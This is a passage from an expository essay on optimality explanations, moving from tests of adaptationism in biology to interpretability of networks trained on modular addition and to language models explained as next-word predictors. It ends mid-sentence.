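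Orzack and Sober proposed that biologists carry out 40 or 50 such studies, and thought that if 45 of 50 traits passed, adaptationism would be correct. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". One difficulty is that no list of all traits exists from which to draw a fair sample, and biologists tend to build optimality models for traits they already expect selection to have shaped. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, adds that biologists seldom use these models to claim that selection was the only important influence. Usually they want to represent selection's part accurately, and a model can do that even if the trait fails the test. The test is more useful for a single trait than for settling the general argument about adaptationism.

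### Measuring the distance from an optimum

A pass or a fail also leaves out how close a system comes. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, compare a system with the optimum and with what its parts would achieve if their settings were random. They describe the possible settings θ by the probability distribution

P(θ) ∝ e^(βU(θ))

where *U* is how well the system performs the proposed function. If β is 0, all settings are equally likely and nothing has favoured good performance. As β increases, the distribution concentrates on the best settings. The researchers estimate β from data, test whether it is above 0, and convert it into a score:

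score = (U − U_random) / (U_max − U_random)

A cell that grows at 4 when the maximum is 5 reaches 80 per cent of the maximum. Its score is 2/3 if random settings give an average of 2, but only 0.09 if they give an average of 3.9.

Młynarski and colleagues applied this to 250 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The proposed function was to respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. For 204 of the neurons, the pattern of light they responded to served this function better than 95 per cent of random patterns. The population scored 0.69, but that average includes a group of 135 neurons that scored 0.94 and a group of 20 that scored near 0. Those 20 may serve another function or face other constraints. Cells in the rat retina scored 0.85 for signalling the difference between the incoming light and the light predicted from earlier input. They did worse than random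 settings at tracking the light itself, so the method can reject a plausible function.

The positions of neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* scored above 0.9 for keeping the connections to muscles and sense organs short. In this case, though, the researchers used the same data to estimate how steeply the penalty for a connection rises with its length. They warn that a more flexible proposed function makes it easier to claim optimality. The score also depends on which random settings one counts as possible.

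Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, sets a similar standard: define the quantity the system supposedly maximises, work out the physical limits on it, and measure how close the system gets to them. He takes Gould and Lewontin's objection as a caution and notes that their essay contains no calculation. In his best-known example, small lenses in an insect's eye blur the image by diffraction, but large lenses leave room for fewer of them. The best lens width is proportional to the square root of the head's radius, so an insect with a head four times as wide should have lenses twice as wide. Measurements across many species roughly follow this rule.

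Bialek also argues that variation among individuals need not count against optimality. In a model of the human retina, a regular grid of light receptors captured the most information, but over a wide range of conditions a completely random arrangement was only a few per cent worse. Two people could therefore have quite different arrangements and both see almost as well as possible. Orzack and Sober's comparison of individuals should therefore be based on their performance, at least where many designs perform about equally well. This also makes it harder to deduce design from function, because the positions of a retina's receptors can't be inferred from the optimal arrangement even when the retina performs within a few per cent of the optimum.

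## Small networks trained only to add

Researchers can be sure what selection favours in bacteria only when they control it, as in the glycerol experiment. When they train a small neural network on a single arithmetic operation, they control the task completely and can check every answer. The trained network makes no mistakes. This should be the easiest case for top-down reverse engineering.

The networks are trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 modulo a prime number *p*, which means subtracting *p* from the sum if it is *p* or more. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of the prime.

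Knowing what a device computes does not settle how it does so. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cash register, which adds, but could do so in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. Researchers have taken apart networks that add modulo *p*. These networks neither add normally and then subtract *p* if necessary nor store a table of all the answers, though someone might guess either method.

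### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that added modulo 113. A transformer is a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the input. The 113 numbers start as unrelated symbols. During training, the network learns an embedding for each symbol, which is a list of values that represents it in later calculations. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

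Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings arrange the numbers around circles. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, each step from one number to the next is about 51.4 degrees, and seven steps complete the circle. A sum and that sum minus *p* therefore fall at the same point, so adding the angles requires no separate step to subtract *p*.

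The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The network then compares this result with each possible answer *c*:

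cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With a single frequency, though, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies:

| Possible answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum of k = 1 and 2 | Sum of k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
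| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. The lead grows because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 different frequencies modulo 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth was present in the embeddings, but later parts of the network hardly used it. A formula built from the five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, so the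 rest of the network's activity was slightly harmful noise.

Nobody deduced this algorithm from the task. The first clue was that the weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves, which surprised Nanda and colleagues. Knowing the function did help them recognise what the waves were for, and it can also help an investigator decide where to look. For example, earlier researchers studying modular multiplication had broken the networks' weights into the waves that suit addition, found nearly every frequency present, and concluded that the algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead used waves that suit multiplication and found only a few frequencies.

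The network turns multiplication into addition by replacing each number with a logarithm, and then adds with angles. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and gets 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. An investigator who had thought carefully about the mathematics of the function would have had a reason to look for this method first.

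### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda's algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza. Both first place the numbers on a circle. A clock network then adds the two angles, whereas a pizza network finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies inside the circle.

For 4 and 5 modulo 7, with *k* = 1, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is on the edge at 51.4 degrees. The two points are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one such line, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, and the network only has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

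The weakness of this method is that midpoints near the centre are hard to assign to a slice. The pair 3 and 6 also adds up to 2, but its midpoint is only 0.22 of the way out. The scores shrink accordingly:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

A second frequency can make up for this. With *k* = 2, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the circle. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A clock network cut down to three circles still got every sum right.

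The extra factor in the pizza score gives one way to tell pizza networks from clock networks. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the inputs, *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this score remained among pairs with the same difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network.

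The other test measures how small changes to the embeddings affect the network's scores. A pizza network adds the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. A clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

Both networks had learned the same function perfectly, so an investigator could not have predicted from the function which algorithm each one used. The architecture was more informative. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention makes easy, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, those with little attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the clock.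 The switch between the two was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock.

Many networks fit neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent had embeddings that formed clear circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. These shares depend on a strict definition of a circle and on the mixture of architectures trained. Still, Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unexplained, so it was not known how most of these networks added.

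### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one split a calculation into smaller ones. To add 11 and 8 modulo 15, for example, one can find the remainders of the sum after division by 3 and by 5, which are 1 and 4. The only number from 0 to 14 with those remainders is 4, so the answer is 4.

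A prime has no factors to split it by, but frequencies can do a similar job approximately. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to the answers 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 only to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is on both lists, so the two frequencies together identify it as the answer.

If this is how the networks work, they should need few frequencies even for large numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds up *m* waves with frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ, whenever

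m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for *n* = 113, and eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple waves in many kinds of network without reducing their accuracy.

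This unifies the two algorithms only at a fairly abstract level, because it leaves open how a network computes the waves. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and hundreds of new ones. In the first layer after attention, they grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs formed. In both published networks it was a flat disc, as one would expect of a pizza network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

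Zhong's tests found large differences between networks, so networks that share a first step may still differ in later ones. The disagreement is partly about how much two mechanisms can differ and still count as one algorithm. For a top-down investigator, the answer matters less than it might seem. Knowing the function gives some support to the vague prediction that the network will combine several periodic clues, but not to a detailed prediction about which operations it performs.

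The periodic strategy also appears outside these transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as images.

### From memorising to adding

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking.

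Underneath, the change was gradual. Nanda and colleagues went back over the training run and removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage. A network that answers from memory should hardly be affected, while one that adds with angles should fail. They also tried keeping only the five frequencies, which should have the opposite effect. The results divided the training into three phases:

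| Passes through the training pairs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric algorithm formed, with almost no improvement on the test pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorising parts disappeared, and the network began to answer the test pairs correctly |

The network had thus largely learned the general rule before the rule had any visible effect. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had been interfering with the rule.

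The memorising parts disappeared because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the network gets every training pair right, further training can hardly reduce its errors, but it can still reduce the penalty. Memorising requires storing something for each of about 3,800 pairs, whereas the trigonometric algorithm handles all of them with the same few waves and smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between the two kinds of mechanism. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, Nanda's networks did not learn to generalise.

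This history complicates the claim that the network's function was known exactly. The researchers wanted a network that adds, but training rewarded small weights and correct answers on 30 per cent of the pairs. A table of memorised answers would get all of those pairs right. If an investigator had tested a checkpoint from the 5,000th pass only on training pairs, it would have seemed to be a perfect adder. Anyone who then looked inside it for the best way to add would have misunderstood where most of its answers came from.

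### Deriving the solution as an optimum

The penalty on weights also helps explain why the networks use waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) set out to derive Nanda's result mathematically in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score, for the pair of inputs where this lead is smallest. A network can increase its margin by making all its weights larger, so the fair comparison is between networks whose weights have the same overall size. When the penalty is very small, the network that minimises the training objective comes close to the largest margin possible for weights of that overall size.

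Morwani and colleagues considered a network with one layer of neurons, each of which squares its input. A neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Each set can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The neuron's average contribution to the margin depends on the product of the three waves' strengths at each frequency, while the limit on weights applies to the sum of the squared strengths.

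A short calculation shows why it is best for a neuron to use only one frequency. Suppose the squares of the wave strengths add up to 1. If all three sets of weights use the same single frequency, each wave has a strength of √(1/3), and the product of the three strengths is about 0.19. If they split their weight equally between two frequencies, each wave has a strength of √(1/6), and the product for each frequency is about 0.07. The two products add up to only 0.14.

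The network as a whole, by contrast, does best to use every frequency. Suppose that the limit on weights allows the waves in the scores a total strength of 3. Modulo 7, putting all of it into one frequency gives a lead of 3 × 0.38, or about 1.1, whereas dividing it equally among all three gives 3.5. Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin is

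√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

and that every network that reaches it consists of neurons with one frequency each and uses every frequency at least once.

The optimality assumption succeeds here, but only after one corrects the objective. Morwani and colleagues also constructed networks that add perfectly without concentrating on particular frequencies. These networks are worse only because they achieve a smaller margin for the size of their weights, and a description such as "trained to add" leaves out the weights.

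Bowers and Davis objected that researchers who model perception can always find an objective that makes the result optimal. The same objection could be made here, since Morwani and colleagues knew the result they wanted to explain and chose an unusual measure of weight size that made the proof work. But the penalty was part of the training procedure, so they did not have to invent it, and their theory predicted an exact maximum that trained networks then approached. The theorem does not apply to networks with a more common type of neuron and the usual penalty, and the neurons in those networks only came close to using a single frequency.

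The optimum also does not describe Nanda's transformer, which used five frequencies instead of all 56. McCracken and colleagues found that simple networks switch from using every frequency to using a handful when they have a second layer or learn their own embeddings, but they do not know why. An optimum derived for one architecture can therefore describe another poorly, even when both perform the same function without error.

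### What the learning rule changes

Networks with the same architecture, data and penalty can still differ in their learning rule, which converts errors into changes to the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied this rule in networks that added modulo 31. Some rules produced networks that only memorised, even after 15,000 passes through the data. All the rules that led to generalisation produced the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied widely.

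Sager and colleagues estimated this number from the strength of each neuron's outgoing connections, *a*:

effective number = (sum of all a)² / (sum of all a²)

Four neurons with strengths of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give an effective number of 2² / 2 = 2. With a standard learning rule, the effective number in the first layer was about 154 out of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then adjusted the rule so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. The effective number rose to 254, and accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

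The explanation again involves the penalty on weights. A neuron stays in use if its learning signal offsets the decay of its weights. Under the standard rule, some neurons receive weak signals and fall out of use. When Sager and colleagues switched a finished network to the adjusted rule, the work spread to nearly all the neurons within a few hundred passes.

The 84 idle neurons are an effect of the learning rule, not a requirement of the task. An investigator who found them would be wrong to conclude that the task needs only the other neurons, or that the network is economical by design. Which arrangement is better depends on the purpose. The spread-out version copes better with the loss of random neurons. The concentrated version keeps its accuracy above 90 per cent until someone removes 62 per cent of its neurons, starting with the weakest, compared with 20 per cent for the spread-out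 version.

The concentrated version also learned subtraction in 640 passes instead of 1,540, and the idle neurons accounted for about two thirds of the difference. These neurons are useful for learning something new, but nothing in the original training favoured them for that reason, so their usefulness is a side effect of the kind Gould and Lewontin described.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

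A defender of top-down explanation can reply that modular addition is too easy to be a good test. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. They call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Two systems that can do the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other.

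Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Networks that engineers had trained only to classify photographs predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex at least as well as models fitted directly to recordings of those neurons. Cao and Yamins take this as a sign that the task forces brains and networks towards similar solutions. They assume only that selection or training has made both reasonably good at the task, not that either is optimal. They also warn that simplified tasks may have many misleading solutions, so the variety that Zhong and colleagues found would probably not surprise them.

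Modular addition supports part of this argument. By their definition, answering all 12,769 pairs is harder than answering only the training pairs, and the harder task rules out a network that has only memorised them. But the remaining solutions are still varied, and include the clock and pizza algorithms and many others.

The definition is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of "hard". A network that classifies photographs can't add modulo 113, so neither task counts as harder than the other. The principle holds only if the set of candidate systems stays the same, but people use larger networks for harder tasks, and a larger network may have more ways of doing any given task. Cao and Yamins recognise this and recommend networks just large enough for the task.

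A good match with the brain is not conclusive either. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so someone who compared only their embeddings would find a close resemblance and could easily miss that the networks then compute the sum differently. Cao and Yamins's argument gives researchers a reason to look for shared mechanisms in systems that perform the same difficult task, but they still have to look inside both systems to check.

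Reverse engineering a network is also harder when nobody knows an algorithm for its task. Once Nanda and colleagues had noticed the waves, they could use identities that mathematicians had known for centuries to write down a complete algorithm for addition and test each step. But people mostly train large networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a face or continuing a conversation. Researchers then have no detailed hypothesis to test against the network's parts. Even if hard tasks have few solutions, knowing this is of limited help to researchers who cannot describe any of them.

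A table of 12,769 answers settles what the function is for addition modulo 113, but sometimes even the function is unclear. He et al. want interpretability researchers to use Marr's three levels, and observe that most have studied the physical parts of networks while comparatively few have asked what the networks compute and why. Their example is deception by AI systems. Before looking for a mechanism, a researcher would have to say what counts as lying for such a system and what purpose the lie serves in its overall behaviour.

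## Language models explained by next-word prediction

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that produces text. People use these models to write programs, answer medical questions and prove theorems, but engineers first train them only to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of a word) of a text, usually one from the Internet. Because engineers have to specify this objective before training starts, one can try to explain a language model as the best possible predictor of text.

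The network gives every possible next word a probability, and its loss at each position is

loss = −ln(probability it gave to the word that came next)

Suppose "letter" follows "I wrote a" in 60 per cent of texts and "book" follows in the other 40. A network that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A network that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, even though it also ranks "letter" first. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often people write each word, so an optimal predictor reproduces the mistakes people commonly write as well as the truths.

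McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call this way of explaining language models the teleological approach. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it.) Following the psychologist John Anderson, they ask what goal a system has, what environment it pursues that goal in, and what limits its computation. For a language model, the answers are next-word prediction, Internet text and the transformer architecture. They expect a system to have problems when people use it for something other than the task that shaped it, much as humans get back pain because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

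Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place this approach at Marr's computational level. They recommend starting with a language model's objective because people defined it, while most of what goes on inside the model is hard to interpret. They also recommend comparing models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, even where the match is rough, because departures from the ideal show which behaviour needs an algorithmic explanation.

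### Probable answers and common tasks

McCoy and colleagues looked for signs of next-word prediction in tasks with exactly one right answer, where the answer's probability as a piece of text should not matter. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx".

Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

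P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When McCoy and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a coded sentence that asked about building "a bridge of their owl", it decoded the last word as "own". To illustrate with invented ratios, suppose an imperfect decoder treats the coded word as 9 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own". If "own" is 50 times as common as "owl" in that position, the model will favour "own" by 50 to 9. A model with more practice at the cipher might treat "owl" as 99 times as likely, and would then favour "owl" by 99 to 50. A perfect decoder would rule out "own" completely, so the word's frequency would make no difference.

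For the main test they took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to get sentences that were more improbable still. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Other tasks gave similar results, both for probable answers and for tasks that are common on the Internet:

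| Task for GPT-4 | Probable answer or common task | Improbable answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% (ordinary sentences) | 53% (shuffled sentences) |
| Counting letters | 97% (when there are 30) | 17% (when there are 29) |
| Decoding ordinary sentences | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Sorting words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
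| Applying a formula | 33% (× 9/5, + 32) | 0% (× 7/5, + 31) |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use.

These figures are now out of date, but the comparisons were well chosen. Shifting letters by 2 is hardly more difficult than shifting them by 1. Alphabetical order appears in internet text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions. One result didn't fit, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggested that GPT-4's training text might have had a different mix of shifts.

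GPT-4's errors were also consistent with the theory. With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, its answers were often well-known quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When the input provides almost no information, the best guess under Bayes' rule is whatever text is most probable in general.

This is limited evidence about optimality. An ideal predictor would have learned the cipher exactly and made none of these mistakes. The explanation therefore needs a predictor that is good but not optimal, and it relies mostly on the assumption about function. It also predicts only which condition will be harder, not by how much, and Orzack and Sober thought that predicting a trend was too weak a test of optimality. Such effects are also not unique to next-word predictors. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*,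 note that people, too, judge the logic of an argument partly by what they already know about the world.

A better test of whether a task's frequency affects learning is to change that frequency and train again. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) did this by adding two tasks to the training text at controlled frequencies, for models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. So frequency matters, but how much depends on the size of the network, which is a constraint rather than part of the objective.

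### A model trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning, adjusting the model to earn more reward for solving reasoning problems. The model wrote out a "chain of thought" before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

On rare tasks, o1 did much better than GPT-4. When the task was to make a word from the second letters of other words, instead of the first letters, GPT-4 scored only 3 per cent and o1 scored 99.9 per cent. But o1 used far more tokens on second letters than on first letters, so the rare task was apparently still harder. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with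 *i*, o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a full explanation has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has gone through. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They could attribute any improvement to o1's training in reasoning and any remaining weakness to next-word prediction, and OpenAI had not published how much of each the model received.

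Later cipher tests are consistent with this account. In *CipherBank* (2025), ordinary chat models tended to produce fluent but wrong text, while reasoning models followed the cipher's pattern more closely but made mistakes applying it. The method in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generates a written strategy for the model to follow, and it helped most with the less common shifts. Some of the earlier gap therefore arose because the models failed to apply a procedure that they could follow once it was spelled out.

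### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles so that answering them no longer requires a trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A group of 100 people answered 50.5 per cent of the originals correctly and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones.

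Most of the models' errors on altered riddles came from inventing a trick, and memorisation seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a riddle and checked whether the model could continue it nearly word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorised better, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles. We would expect this if a familiar text makes its usual continuation too probable.

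The models differed a lot, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent right overall, and its accuracy fell least on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, so their results are weak evidence of how the same models perform with it. Reasoning had not removed the problem in earlier models. According to *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 fell back on familiar solutions when given altered versions of well-known problems, sometimes against an explicit instruction. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar failures in all eleven models it covers.

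### A failure that the objective doesn't explain

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed at the seemingly simple task of copying a string of symbols. The researchers built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly.

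Regular strings were harder to copy even though each of their symbols is easier to predict, so probable text is not always easier for a model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position. In their account, a model that is copying finds its place by searching the original for a stretch that matches what it has just written, and a repetitive string contains many matches.

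They then changed the positional encoding so that the network treats text as a grid, in which a copied symbol lies directly below its original or a fixed number of columns away. Small networks trained to copy with this encoding made no errors, even on strings up to 1,000 times as long as those in training. Language models with up to 1.4 billion weights also copied better after some further training and did about as well as before on tests of common sense. The objective was the same with both encodings, so someone who reasoned from the objective alone would have missed the cause. The experiment doesn't show that the same change would repair the largest models, which Wen and colleagues could not rebuild.

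### The beliefs of an ideal predictor

The evidence so far concerns what models write, but the optimality assumption has had its clearest success inside a network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from artificial processes and worked out in advance what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of.

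Take a machine with two hidden modes, A and B. In mode A it prints 1 with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise 0. In mode B it prints 1 with a probability of 0.3. After each symbol it switches mode with a probability of 0.2. An observer sees only the symbols. The best the observer can do is to keep a probability *b* that the machine is in mode A, which researchers call a belief. When a 1 appears, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

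b′ = 0.7b / (0.7b + 0.3(1 − b))

and the possible switch then changes it to

new b = 0.8b′ + 0.2(1 − b′)

A belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.62 after a 1. A second 1 raises it to about 0.68, whereas a 0 lowers it to about 0.45. If the 0 comes before the 1, the belief ends at 0.55 instead, so it depends on the order of the symbols as well as how many of each there are.

With two modes, every belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one mode. For one three-mode process that Shai and colleagues used, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. They found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced this fractal, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol and was given no information about the modes or the triangle.

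The activations also held more information than predicting the next symbol requires. Two beliefs can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones, and Shai and colleagues found that the networks kept information about the whole future, in some cases spread over several layers. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* gives a more general reason to expect this, because it argues that a next-word predictor should represent whatever summary of the past is sufficient for predicting what follows. For a process with hidden states, that summary is the belief.

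The map alone doesn't show that the network uses this information. The calculation was possible only because the researchers had built the process themselves. The corresponding figure can't be drawn for a commercial language model, because nobody can write down the hidden states behind Internet text.

A transformer can't easily carry out the ideal calculation either. The ideal observer updates step by step, and how much a new symbol matters depends on the belief so far. A single layer of attention instead reads all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. In the two-mode example, the natural substitute is

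b ≈ 0.5 + the sum of ±0.12 × 0.6^d

where each 1 counts as plus, each 0 as minus, and *d* is the number of symbols that have appeared since. A lone 1 moves the belief by 0.12, and each possible switch of mode shrinks its effect to 0.6 of what it was.

| Symbols seen, oldest first | Ideal belief | Belief from adding contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 1, 0 | 0.447 | 0.452 |
| 1, 1 | 0.675 | 0.692 |
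| 1, 1, 0 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.697 | 0.735 |

The sum overshoots when the same symbol keeps appearing, because an ideal observer learns less from a symbol that it already expected.

In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the ideal equations to allow for this limit on attention. The modified equations predicted in detail how one-layer transformers distributed their attention and what shapes their activations formed, including where these differed from the ideal. In deeper networks, later layers refined the result.

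This is a much better use of a constraint than the ones Gould and Lewontin complained about. The constraint comes from the known design of the transformer rather than from a search for an excuse for a bad fit. The predictions it leads to about a network's interior are precise and could have been wrong.

### What a language model is for

Training rewarded these small transformers only for predicting the next symbol. A commercial language model is harder to describe, because what its training rewarded, what it computes and what its users want from it can all differ.

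A model trained only on next-word prediction may respond to an exam question with another exam question, since exam questions often come in lists. A user would call this a failure, but it may be an excellent prediction. Ku and colleagues give another example in which it is unclear what counts as "optimal". The probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates violated rules of this kind in much the same way as people's do. These are errors in reasoning about probability, but a perfect predictor of the training text might well make them too, because people wrote that text.

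Predictive training also rewards a model for using any hint in the preceding text. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) gives this as a reason developers add further training, since users don't always intend the model to use every hint. When decoding a message, GPT-4 once wrote "This decryption" instead of "This decision", apparently because its instructions had mentioned a cipher.

In the further training, people compare a model's answers, and developers reward the model for answers of the kind people preferred. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The quantity to maximise is now

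expected reward = the sum of P(answer) × reward(answer)

and its optimum is different. Say that 60 per cent of texts give a wrong answer to some question and 40 per cent give the right one. The best next-word predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns nothing, the model with the highest expected reward gives it a probability of 1. No model can be optimal by both standards.

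Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model's probabilities. If the penalty has a strength of β, the best compromise is
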